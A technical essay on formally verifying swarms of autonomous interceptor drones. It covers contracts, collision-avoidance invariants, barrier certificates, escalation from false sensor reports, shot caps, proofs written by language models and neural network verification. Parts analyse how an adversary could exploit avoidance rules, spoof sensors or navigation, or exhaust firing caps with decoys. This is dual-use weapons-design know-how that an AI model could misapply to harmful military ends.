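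## When guarantees on single units add up to a guarantee on the force

The duel bound can fail when drones in different duels affect each other, for example when two interceptors' paths cross. Assume-guarantee reasoning can account for these effects without a model of the whole force. The analyst gives each unit a contract, which pairs an assumption about the unit's surroundings with a guarantee about its own behaviour. Checking a contract requires modelling only that unit and its assumption. The analyst then has to show that all the assumptions are true.

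### The proof rule

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes a contract as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that component M has property P in any surroundings that satisfy the assumption A. The simplest rule combines two components:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The symbol ∥ means the components run together, and "true" means there is no assumption. For example, M₁ might be an interceptor that lands without a collision if its pad is empty, and M₂ a controller that never sends a drone to an occupied pad. Together they ensure a landing without a collision.

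The rule saves work because an assumption can be much simpler than the component it describes. Two interceptors, each with 2,401 local states, have about 5.8 million joint states. If an assumption with three states can replace one of the interceptors, the number of joint states falls to 7,203.

Neighbours in a swarm depend on each other, so their assumptions are circular and this simple rule doesn't apply. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) gives a small example. Two components feed each other, and each assumes that its inputs are positive and guarantees that its outputs are positive. If each component copies its input instantly, both signals could be −1 without either component breaking its contract, because neither assumption holds. If copying takes one step and both signals start positive, they stay positive.

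Contracts that depend on each other in a circle are sound if each guarantee depends only on what the neighbours did earlier. Suppose that 50 interceptors each start inside their own corridor of airspace. The contract is that if an interceptor's neighbours have been in their corridors at every step up to t, the interceptor is in its own corridor at step t + 1. Then no interceptor ever strays. If one did, there would be a first step at which this happened. All the interceptors were in their corridors until then, so by its contract this one must be in its corridor at that step too, which is a contradiction.

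The argument does not depend on the number 50, so one check of an interceptor and its neighbours covers every m. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses a similar induction over time for systems with fallback controllers. The components in those systems update at different rates, so each component's guarantee has to last until that component's next update.

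### Why assumptions about Red must be physical

An analyst can check that Blue's interceptors meet each other's assumptions, but Red has no reason to behave as Blue's proof assumes. If Red learns that the proof assumes attackers never ram interceptors, it could gain by ramming them. Assumptions about Red therefore have to rest on what its drones can physically do. For instance, a limit of 40 metres per second on attackers' speed might follow from engine power and drag, with a margin for dives and tailwinds. The analyst has to revise this limit whenever Red gets a better drone.

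A circle of contracts can also be fragile. If an attacker knocks interceptor 7 out of its corridor, the assumptions of interceptors 6 and 8 are no longer true. Their contracts then allow them to leave their corridors too, which would break their neighbours' assumptions, and so on around the circle. The others may still stay in their corridors, but the proof no longer guarantees it. A better contract would require each interceptor to stay in its corridor unless another drone enters it.

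*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) gives a proof rule for teams that face opponents. For each team member, the analyst must prove that it can achieve its own goal in any surroundings that satisfy a stated assumption, and that the agents around it, including any opponents, satisfy that assumption. It follows that the team can achieve all the goals together.

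Mikulski and colleagues tested the rule on robots that must deliver a package in a factory without running out of energy. With three robots, the model of the whole system had about 550,000 states, and the search for a strategy timed out. They guessed that one robot could deliver the package alone, so the others only had to save energy. Checking these goals separately involved 27,000 states and took less than a hundredth of a second. With four robots, the separate checks timed out too.

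In another test, the robots had to work in pairs. The model of the whole system no longer fit in memory at four robots, while checking the pairs separately worked for six but timed out at eight. Mikulski and colleagues say the main challenge is choosing the assumptions and splitting up the goal, which they did by hand.

### Claims that hold for the force if they hold for each unit

The simplest case is the rule that no interceptor ever fires outside the box. If each interceptor obeys this rule whatever its surroundings do, the whole force obeys it for every m and n, because the claim about the force only repeats the claim about a single unit for each interceptor.

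Even this claim may depend on an unstated assumption about Red. The software checks the drone's estimated position, and Red may be able to interfere with satellite navigation. If the estimate can be wrong by 300 metres, an interceptor might fire up to 300 metres outside the box. One solution is to shrink the box in the software by 300 metres on every side, but the analyst still needs a physical reason why the error can't be larger.

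Limits on totals, such as the number of rounds fired, add up too.

Claims about pairs, such as "no two interceptors collide", are harder to verify because each drone's safety depends on how others move. A force of 50 interceptors has 1,225 pairs, and a manoeuvre that avoids one collision may cause another.

### Keeping any number of aircraft apart

*Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, 2013) solves this problem for any number of cooperating aircraft. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. An invariant therefore always holds, and it can be proved without searching the joint states.

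The proof shows that no two aircraft ever come within a distance p of each other. This property is not an invariant by itself, because two aircraft flying towards each other may be just over p apart now and too close a moment later. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition that also ensures enough room to turn.

In the Big Disc policy, each aircraft flies at a constant speed and can turn in a circle of radius r. It has a buffer disc of radius 2r, which stays centred on the aircraft during normal flight. When the gap between two discs shrinks to p, both discs stop moving and each aircraft circles inside its own disc, which is just large enough to hold a circle of radius r through its centre. An aircraft may return to normal flight only when it is at the centre of its disc.

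The invariant consists of three conditions:

- In normal flight, each aircraft is at the centre of its disc.
- The gap between any two discs is at least p.
- Each aircraft is in a position to stay inside its disc by turning as tightly as it can.

Each aircraft stays inside its disc and the discs stay at least p apart, so the aircraft also stay at least p apart. Each condition concerns one aircraft or one pair, so a proof for two arbitrary aircraft holds for any number of them. The proof also covers new aircraft that join while others are already circling.

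For drones that fly at 20 metres per second and turn at up to half a radian per second, r is 40 metres. With p = 10 metres, the centres of two discs must stay at least 170 metres apart. A second policy, Small Discs, reduces this to 90 metres by giving each aircraft a disc of radius r that lies to its left or right, with the aircraft on the edge. An aircraft can switch its disc to the other side if there is room. In the model, aircraft switch one at a time, because two that switched simultaneously could move their discs into the same space.

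The proof scripts, written for the theorem prover KeYmaeraD, are 330 and 309 lines long. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) describes earlier proofs in the same logic for any number of cars on a straight highway. Luckcuck and colleagues note that KeYmaeraD has also been used to verify control algorithms for surgical robots.

In Loos and colleagues' two-dimensional model, discs can stop the instant they get too close. If two real drones fly toward each other at 20 metres per second each and react 0.2 seconds late, the gap shrinks by another eight metres, so the analyst has to enlarge p.

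### Barrier certificates

Barrier certificates also prevent collisions, but they correct a drone's movements continuously instead of switching to a fixed manoeuvre. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive when the drones are safe and negative when they are not. The software then allows only accelerations for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh³

where γ is a positive constant. The drones can use up their safety margin quickly while h is large, but only slowly as h approaches zero. At zero, h may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. "h ≥ 0" is therefore an invariant.

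Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, define safety for a pair of robots by the distance they need to stop:

distance − (closing speed)² / (2(a₁ + a₂)) ≥ D

Here a₁ and a₂ are the robots' maximum accelerations, and D is the smallest distance allowed between them. If two drones fly straight at each other at 20 metres per second each and can both brake at 5 metres per second squared, they must start braking by the time they are 80 metres plus D apart.

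*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory for remote experiments with robot swarms. More than 30 times per second, its software calculates the permitted movement closest to each robot's planned one. In one experiment, ten robots swapped positions without colliding.

The number of conditions grows only with the number of pairs, but the conditions can conflict. An interceptor with others approaching from both sides may have no acceleration that satisfies both conditions. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the robots' movements satisfy all the conditions at once, so a separate proof for each pair is not enough.

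### What remains when other vehicles are hostile

Loos and colleagues' theorem holds only "while all aircraft follow Control", the part of the model that contains the avoidance rules. Interceptors that follow these rules among themselves but ignore attackers will avoid each other, as long as Red doesn't damage them or push them off course. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will avoid attackers.

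If interceptors also try to avoid attackers, Red can exploit this by flying an attacker close to an interceptor, which makes the interceptor break off its pursuit and start circling. The interceptor then stays inside a disc whose position Red can work out, so it is easier to target. The theorem guarantees only separation, so a force whose drones circle forever satisfies it even if all the other attackers reach the site.

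The braking formula also relies on cooperation, because it adds the two robots' accelerations. If the other drone is hostile, it may speed up instead of braking, and a₁ + a₂ becomes a₁ − a₂. Suppose an interceptor can brake at 8 metres per second squared, an attacker can accelerate at 5, and they are closing at 40 metres per second. They need about 62 metres to stop closing if both brake, but about 267 if the attacker accelerates. If both have the same acceleration, the interceptor can't reduce the closing speed by braking until the attacker reaches its top speed, so it has to swerve, which this formula doesn't cover.

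In *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, Usevitch and Panagou (2021) write that earlier work on barrier functions typically assumed every agent complied. Their method assumes that each hostile agent moves in whatever way reduces safety fastest. If the friendly agents can always make up for the combined effect, the system stays safe whatever the hostile agents do within their physical limits. The friendly agents must know which agents are hostile, what those limits are, and, whenever they update their controls, where every agent is.

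Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, extends this to barrier functions whose values are matrices. These can combine constraints, for example by requiring that a certain number out of a larger set hold. In principle, this might cover a claim like "at least eight of the ten approaches have an interceptor", which is closer to a force claim than keeping pairs apart. The method adds a safety margin proportional to the time between control updates, because drones keep moving during that time.

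It is hard to prove that enough control is always available. In *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) base their barrier function on how soon a pursuer could hit an aircraft that kept flying straight. They prove that the aircraft are safe from every possible pursuer if the software can always find a control that satisfies the barrier condition, but they do not determine when it can.

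The version they simulated replaces the worst possible pursuer with one that follows a fixed rule, and uses a neural network to estimate the time to collision. They acknowledge that this gives up the worst-case guarantee. The table shows collisions per 100 seconds for eight aircraft, alone or with three pursuers.

| Pursuers' top speed | No avoidance | Distance-based barrier | Time-based barrier |
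|---|---|---|---|
| No pursuers | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| 10% below the aircraft's | 5.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 50% above the aircraft's | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 |

The time-based barrier prevents 98% of collisions when the pursuers are slower, but only 62% when they are faster. A better controller might raise the 62%, but in open space a pursuer that is faster and at least as agile can eventually catch any single aircraft.

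### Team goals that no unit can guarantee

Some claims about the force don't follow from contracts on single units, even when every unit keeps its contract. Mikulski and colleagues give an example with two trains that share a tunnel. A controller gives a green light to one waiting train at a time. Together, the trains can ensure that both keep using the tunnel forever if each one waits after a trip until the other gets a green light before queuing again. Neither train can ensure its own continued use alone, because the controller might serve the other one forever.

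The pair therefore succeeds, but their rule for individual goals can't prove it. A second version of the rule allows a contract for a group of agents, and a contract for the pair is enough to prove that it succeeds. In the worst case, the group has to include the whole team, and the check is then no easier than ordinary model checking. Pairs of interceptors that can stop an attacker only by closing in from both sides need joint contracts for the same reason.

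### One false report and a chain of shots

A force can also behave dangerously even when every unit follows a cautious rule. Suppose two swarms patrol near each other, and every drone fires only after its sensor reports incoming fire, then answers each report with two shots at the other side.

If the sensors never make mistakes, no unit ever fires. The proof uses the same induction as for the corridors. If no unit has fired so far, there are no reports, so no unit fires at the next step.

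Suppose that one Blue sensor reports a shot that never happened. The Blue drone fires two shots, Red's sensors report both, and Red fires four back. Blue then fires eight, and so on. The tenth exchange has 1,024 shots and brings the total to 2,046. If each exchange takes three seconds, the swarms reach that total within half a minute, even though every drone has followed its rule.

Escalation depends on how many shots each shot provokes on average. If sensors detect 40% of shots, each shot provokes 0.8 more, and a false report leads to an average of ten shots before the exchange dies out. If they detect 60%, each shot provokes 1.2 more, and the exchange may grow without limit. A better sensor can therefore make escalation worse. Tests of a single drone can't reveal this, because the average also depends on how the other side responds.

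False reports also become more likely as the forces grow. Suppose that each of 1,000 Blue drones has one encounter with each of 1,000 Red drones, and each encounter has a one-in-a-million chance of a false report. For a single Blue drone, the chance of at least one false report is only about 0.1%. Across all million encounters, if they are independent, it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

To reduce this to 1%, each encounter would need a false-report rate of about one in 100 million.

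Independence is a strong assumption, because glare from the sun could trigger hundreds of sensors at once. Without independence, the chance of at least one false report could be anywhere between one in a million and 100%, although the average number of false reports is still one. Red could also cause false reports deliberately, with flashes or decoys. A worst-case proof would have to assume that it does, unless the sensors can physically distinguish flashes and decoys from real shots.

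### Limiting the total with hard caps

Loos and colleagues argue that air traffic is already too complex for people to predict every scenario from the interactions of a few aircraft. The American directive on autonomous weapons also requires analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, and the escalation example supports this concern. Still, some properties of an interacting force can be proved from its parts, because a hard cap on each unit also caps the total.

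Suppose each of 50 Blue interceptors can fire at most two shots before a human authorises more. Blue can then fire at most 100 shots without human approval, whatever Red does and however many false reports there are. In the doubling example, Blue fires 2, 8 and 32 shots in its first three turns and has only 58 left for the fourth.

The drones' ammunition already sets a cap, but a much higher one. With 50 drones on each side and four shots per drone, the exchange would end in the ninth round of fire, after all 400 shots had been fired.

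Low caps also weaken the defence. If each shot stops at most one attacker, 50 interceptors capped at two shots each can stop at most 100 attackers before a human intervenes, even if the interceptors carry more ammunition. Red could also use up the cap with cheap decoys. The cap also doesn't make a first mistaken shot less likely.

If each interceptor can fire at most two shots, the cap on total shots also grows with the force, reaching 2,000 for 1,000 interceptors. To limit the force to ten shots for any m, a designer could give it ten digital tokens and require a drone to spend one for each shot. A drone that passes a token to another deletes its own copy first, and the receiver accepts each transfer only once. The invariant is that shots fired plus unspent tokens never exceed ten. A lost radio message only reduces the number of shots left, but a forged one could break the limit, so the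 proof also has to assume that Red can't forge messages.

### Proofs written by language models

Finding a strong enough invariant is often the hardest part of a proof that covers every m. *Quokka* (2025), which studies invariants for program loops, notes that an invariant can be correct but too weak to prove the desired property. For example, "every drone has a position" is an invariant of any swarm, but it doesn't rule out collisions.

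Language models can now do much of this work. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, study protocols that networked computers use to coordinate, for instance to agree on whether to commit a transaction. They write that finding invariants for such protocols often takes experts weeks or months. Their tool combines a language model with model checkers:

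1. A model checker looks for a state that satisfies all the conditions found so far but from which one step would violate the property.
2. It searches backwards for states that could lead there. If it reaches an initial state, the protocol has a real flaw.
3. Otherwise, the language model proposes conditions that rule out the bad state.
4. The model checkers test the proposals and discard those that fail. The process repeats until the conditions form an invariant.

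The tool found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test, while the same language model working alone found 23. In one case, the model alone made 44 attempts and ran out of time. Its proposals contained many correct conditions but always included some that were too strong, and it couldn't identify which to remove. With the tool, the model needed two calls and less than three minutes.

The search uses small networks of fixed size, but the proof system TLAPS then confirmed that all 29 invariants hold for the unlimited versions of the protocols. AI agents wrote most of these proofs with little human help.

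Other work suggests that such proofs could extend to a drone's software. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that the AI agent Claude Code took about 96 hours to develop a machine-checked proof about a stage of a compiler. The researchers guided it and reviewed the results but wrote none of the formal proof.

These proofs can be checked without trusting the language model. *ShannonProver* (2026), a system for cryptographic proofs, lets AI agents choose the steps, but a separate program rechecks the finished proof from scratch and rejects it if there are gaps. An agent's mistake wastes time but can't get a false proof accepted.

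Breaking a problem into contracts can help here too. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) finds invariants in pieces. If one invariant shows that a component guarantees R whenever A holds, and another shows that it guarantees G whenever R holds, then the component guarantees G whenever A holds.

For the defended site, these tools could make it much easier to prove that interceptors stay apart or that the force never fires more than ten shots, and practical to redo the proofs after every software update. But a single check could still take more than 400 seconds for the hardest protocol in Cao and colleagues' test.

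A proof checker can't check whether the opponent model is realistic. In *MASTA* (2026), AI agents turn written descriptions of security protocols into formal models and write the properties to prove. These models use the standard Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the whole network but can't break the encryption. That would be a reasonable model of Red's interference with the radio messages that carry tokens, but it doesn't cover how fast Red's attackers fly, whether they ram interceptors or what they can do to sensors.

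Better proof-writing can't prove a false claim, such as a guarantee that 50 interceptors with four rounds each will stop all 300 attackers. Since parameterized verification is undecidable, no tool can prove every true claim either.

Designing a good policy is a separate task from proving that it works. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) describes a method that discovers protocols by itself but still has difficulty finding ones that work for any number of processes. In the paper's experiments, GPT and Gemini models found a known protocol for reaching agreement, but they often needed people to supply counterexamples for a harder problem with no known solution.

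## From the verified model to real drones with learned controllers

A proof about a model covers a real interceptor only if the model allows everything the interceptor can do. In many of the models so far, drones move on a grid in fixed steps and follow short written rules. A real drone moves continuously, receives late and slightly wrong information about its surroundings, and may take its commands from a neural network.

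### Continuous motion

An analyst can reduce continuous motion to a finite number of states by dividing each quantity into intervals. In a two-dimensional model, four numbers describe a drone's position and velocity, so 100 intervals per number give 100^4, or 10^8, cells for one drone. If the site is one kilometre across, each cell is ten metres wide. The table shows the number of joint cells for a group of drones.

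| Drones | 10 intervals per number | 100 intervals per number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10^8 | 10^16 |
| 10 | 10^40 | 10^80 |
| 100 | 10^400 | 10^800 |

At 100,000 cells per second, searching the finer grid takes 17 minutes for one drone and about 3,200 years for two. Searching the coarser grid for two drones takes 17 minutes, but its cells are 100 metres wide. Describing each drone with four numbers also leaves out tilt and rotation. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) train neural networks to keep drones apart, and their most realistic model of a small quadcopter has 12 numbers. With 100 intervals for each number, the grid for a single drone would have 10^24 cells.

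Coarse cells also distort motion. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and the model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. The drone covers two metres per step, so whether it stays in a ten-metre cell or crosses into the next depends on where in the cell it starts. An over-approximation has to allow both outcomes at every step. The modelled drone can therefore move a whole cell per step, or 100 metres per second, which can cause false alarms.

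### Delay, lost messages and sensor error

In Zhang and colleagues' flight tests, a laptop calculated commands 50 times per second and sent them by radio to as many as eight drones. A controller on board each drone then tried to follow the commands. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 40 centimetres between commands. The drones carried no lidar (a laser range sensor), so the researchers simulated its readings from the drones' positions. A proof about the neural network alone would not cover the interval between commands, the radio link, the onboard controllers or the simulated readings.

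Even small timing errors may break a proven guarantee. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues simulated a hand-designed controller that uses the braking condition described earlier and has a safety proof. Close to 100% of its agents, but not all, avoided collisions. The researchers suspect that the proof doesn't account for the simulation's 0.03-second time steps.

To cover lost messages, the model has to let a drone act on old information. If neighbours broadcast their positions every 0.1 seconds and at most four messages in a row go missing, those positions can be up to half a second old. But if Red can jam the radio for a minute, a neighbour that flies at 20 metres per second could be anywhere within 1,200 metres of its last reported position, so the proof has to work without messages.

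The analyst must make a similar allowance for sensor error. If a position reading can be wrong by one metre, the analyst must prove that the software responds safely to every reading within one metre of the truth. This is hard to prove for a neural network, even for a single decision.

### How to verify one neural network

Neural networks compute in layers. In the most common kind, each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, sums them, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The last step is called ReLU. Verifying the network means proving that its outputs stay within given limits for every input in a given region.

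Suppose a tiny network determines how hard an interceptor brakes. Its input x is the direction of another drone, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The output must never exceed 1.5.

A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so this method gives an upper bound of 2 on the output, which is too high to prove the requirement. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time. The verifier can show this by splitting the region at x = 0. In each half, one neuron is always zero, so the bound falls to 1, which proves the requirement. Most leading tools combine bounding and splitting in this way, which is called branch and bound.

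An exact search can instead consider which neurons are on (positive) and which are off. For each on/off pattern, the output is linear in the input, so linear programming quickly finds its maximum. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns. Many neurons can't switch within a small input region, so the solver has to try both settings only for the rest.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that a single linear program would be enough to verify a network without ReLUs or other nonlinear operations. With ReLUs, deciding whether any input in the region violates the requirement is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, but every known algorithm for deciding whether one exists takes exponential time on some networks.

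Verifying a neural network is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built this way. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable. The first output reaches 1 only if the logical formula is true, and the second rises above 0 if any input is strictly between 0 and 1. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 therefore solves the puzzle. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) corrects flaws in the original proof of NP-completeness and shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. The problem stays hard even if the weights and constants take only three different values.

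### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for verification tools. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The smallest networks had about 100 parameters (weights and constants), and the largest had 138 million. The table shows some of them.

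| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to one image don't change its label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same, for changes of 1/255 per value |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is appropriate in certain encounters |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety condition holds in every state |
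| Quadcopter stability | 275 | 6 | The controller stabilises the aircraft within a region |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how well a tool could verify a drone's controller. The problems for the largest network cover only tiny changes to one image, some of them to a single pixel, while a drone's controller has to work in every situation the drone might meet. The control networks in the table also have at most six inputs. A controller that takes account of five neighbours needs 24 inputs, with four for the drone itself and four for each neighbour.

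The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 competitors gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. An analyst can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.4 instead of 1.5.

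### Why networks in a loop are harder to verify

In flight, the network's output moves the drone, which changes the network's next input. Any imprecision in the bounds for one step carries over to the next.

Suppose an interceptor is at most one metre to the left or right of the centre of its corridor, and its network corrects half of the error at each step. A simple calculation that bounds the position (±1) and the correction (±0.5) separately gives a new position within ±1.5, because it doesn't account for the drone always steering back towards the centre. After ten steps, the real error is at most a millimetre, but the calculated bound is 58 metres.

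The problem gets worse with several drones, because each drone's position is an input to the others' networks. Suppose each interceptor also shifts by a tenth of the error of each of its four neighbours. The real errors still shrink, to at most 35 centimetres after ten steps, but the calculated bound now grows by a factor of 1.9 per step and reaches 613 metres.

Better tools use linear formulas to track how a network's output depends on its input, but they still lose some precision at most of the network's ReLUs. Splitting the starting region into smaller pieces helps, but the number of pieces quickly becomes too large. Ten drones with four numbers each have 40 numbers, and halving each range once creates 2^40 pieces, or about a trillion.

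*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate contest for such loops, with four tools and 12 problems. In one problem, a car's controller with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a safe distance for five seconds when the car in front brakes. The controller makes 50 decisions in that time, and the car's initial speed can vary by less than 1%. A 20-minute battle at the same rate would involve 12,000 decisions.

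*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) shows that for several agents in a loop whose networks have memory, verifying claims that have no time limit is undecidable in general. Its methods can still settle some of these claims by analysing finite runs.

### Working backwards from collisions

Bounds on where drones might go can raise false alarms even when they are fairly precise. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, give an example in which one agent passes a stationary one on the left or the right, depending on where it starts. Their calculation uses convex sets, which have no holes or dents. A convex set that contains both routes also contains the space between them, where the stationary agent is, so the calculation reports a possible collision although none occurs.

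They work backwards, calculating a region that contains every relative position from which the two agents' networks could cause a collision one step later. If the whole region lies inside the collision zone, then by induction over the steps, agents that start apart never collide. With this method, they prove that the moving agent never hits the stationary one.

It gave a different result for two moving agents trained to imitate a standard avoidance algorithm. The networks copied the algorithm closely, but the check showed in 11 seconds that the agents could collide from some positions. The calculation allowed for position errors as large as an agent's radius.

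For larger groups, Dong and colleagues check each pair separately. With ten agents and two layers of 20 neurons per network, each pair took about 320 seconds. All 45 pairs would take four hours in sequence, or a little over five minutes in parallel. At the same rate, the 1,225 pairs in a force of 50 would take about four and a half days on one machine. The ten agents were not trained to avoid each other, so the result was a map of dangerous positions, not a proof of safety. Agents can use the map in flight to check whether a collision is possible at the next step, within two milliseconds per pair.

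### Neural agents in any number

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) proves properties for every number of agents at once. Each agent interprets its situation with a neural network and acts according to written rules. The earlier *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues) analyses what groups of such agents can achieve within a time limit, but only for a known number of agents.

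As in the counter abstraction described earlier, the abstract model tracks a few agents exactly and records only which states the others occupy. Agents can observe which actions others took, but not how many agents took each one. Kouvaros and colleagues prove that checking the abstract model and one small real system gives the right answer for every number of agents when the claim is that something holds in every run after a fixed number of steps.

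Their test case is a colony that needs guarding. Each agent starts with three health points and can have at most four. Guarding takes two points from an agent, and resting restores one if another agent is guarding. If nobody guards, every agent loses three. A network with two layers of four neurons, trained in games with four agents, takes an agent's health as input and determines whether that agent volunteers. Volunteers may then guard or rest.

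The tool showed that two agents can both survive for two steps but not for three. After two steps, each has two points left, so guarding again would be fatal. With three or more agents, at least two can survive for three, four or five steps. These results prove only that a good run exists. The agents are not guaranteed to survive even one step, because all the volunteers might rest.

Even with this tiny network, direct checks of six agents exceeded the one-hour limit at four steps, and checks of the abstract model exceeded it at six steps. A drone's controller would have many more neurons and inputs, and a battle would last for hundreds of steps.

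### Barrier functions learned from eight agents

Zhang and colleagues can run much larger swarms because they don't verify the trained networks. Like hand-designed barrier certificates, their method uses a function h that must never become negative. One network computes h for each agent from its own state and those of its neighbours, and another chooses the agent's movements. The condition on h is

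dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant.

A neighbour's influence on h has to fade to zero at the edge of the sensing range, so that h doesn't jump when a drone enters or leaves. Only a limited number of drones fit within that range without colliding, so each drone has a limited number of neighbours however large the swarm is. Zhang and colleagues prove that if h satisfies the condition in every possible arrangement, and all drones start safely and move in accordance with it, no drone in a swarm of any size ever collides.

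The proof doesn't show that the trained h satisfies the condition. Training, which used eight agents and took about three hours, penalised violations only in the situations that came up. Zhang and colleagues write that formally verifying the trained networks is "difficult, if not impossible". The network that controls movement has about 1,800 hidden neurons, most of which the software evaluates once for every neighbour. The network also weights the neighbours with a function that isn't piecewise linear, so the exact search over on-off patterns doesn't apply directly.

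The evidence for large swarms therefore comes from simulation. With more than 1,000 agents, over 80% avoided every collision, but about 200 could have crashed. In simulations with more space and 128 obstacles, over 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision. In flight, six real drones swapped positions 32 times without colliding. A controller that caused a collision in 9% of swaps would have about a 5% chance of completing all 32 without one.

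Drones can avoid collisions without reaching their goals. In crowded simulations, more agents blocked each other and fewer arrived. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) still uses this controller, but tests larger groups without obstacles because obstacles are known to cause deadlocks.

### Tests against an opponent that adapts

None of these studies tested a controller against an opponent that learns its weaknesses. One problem in Sasaki and colleagues' contest has an intruder aircraft, but it flies a fixed path at constant speed. The environment in Kouvaros and colleagues' guarding game has only one state and never acts. Dong and colleagues' method requires every agent's network, and Blue would not have Red's.

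The closest test to a hostile encounter is one of Zhang and colleagues' flights, in which a person carried a drone on a tripod around the flight area and the other drones avoided it. The carried drone was the same size as the others and moved at up to the same top speed, but the person moved it arbitrarily and wasn't trying to cause a crash. The theorem would not cover an attacker either, because it requires every neighbouring agent to follow the policy. Usevitch hand-designs barrier functions that do allow for hostile agents, but leaves trials on robots to future work.

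Verifying a single network gives a worst-case result for one decision, since the proof covers every input in the region, including any that Red creates deliberately. Extending this to a whole encounter requires verifying the control loop. In Dong and colleagues' method, an analyst could let the attacker make any movement its engine allows, instead of following its network. The set of dangerous positions would be larger, and if the attacker were fast enough to ram the interceptor, no proof of permanent safety would be possible.

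Some claims don't require verifying the network. A short piece of ordinary code between the network and the weapon can block any shot that is outside the marked box or for which the drone has no token. The proof then holds whatever the network requests, so it remains valid after retraining. This doesn't work for the claim that at most q attackers reach the site, because blocking bad commands doesn't produce good ones. Overriding a controller can also make it less effective. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a hand-designed controller kept nearly all the agents apart, but few reached their goals. That controller makes an agent brake as hard as possible whenever it finds no permitted command.
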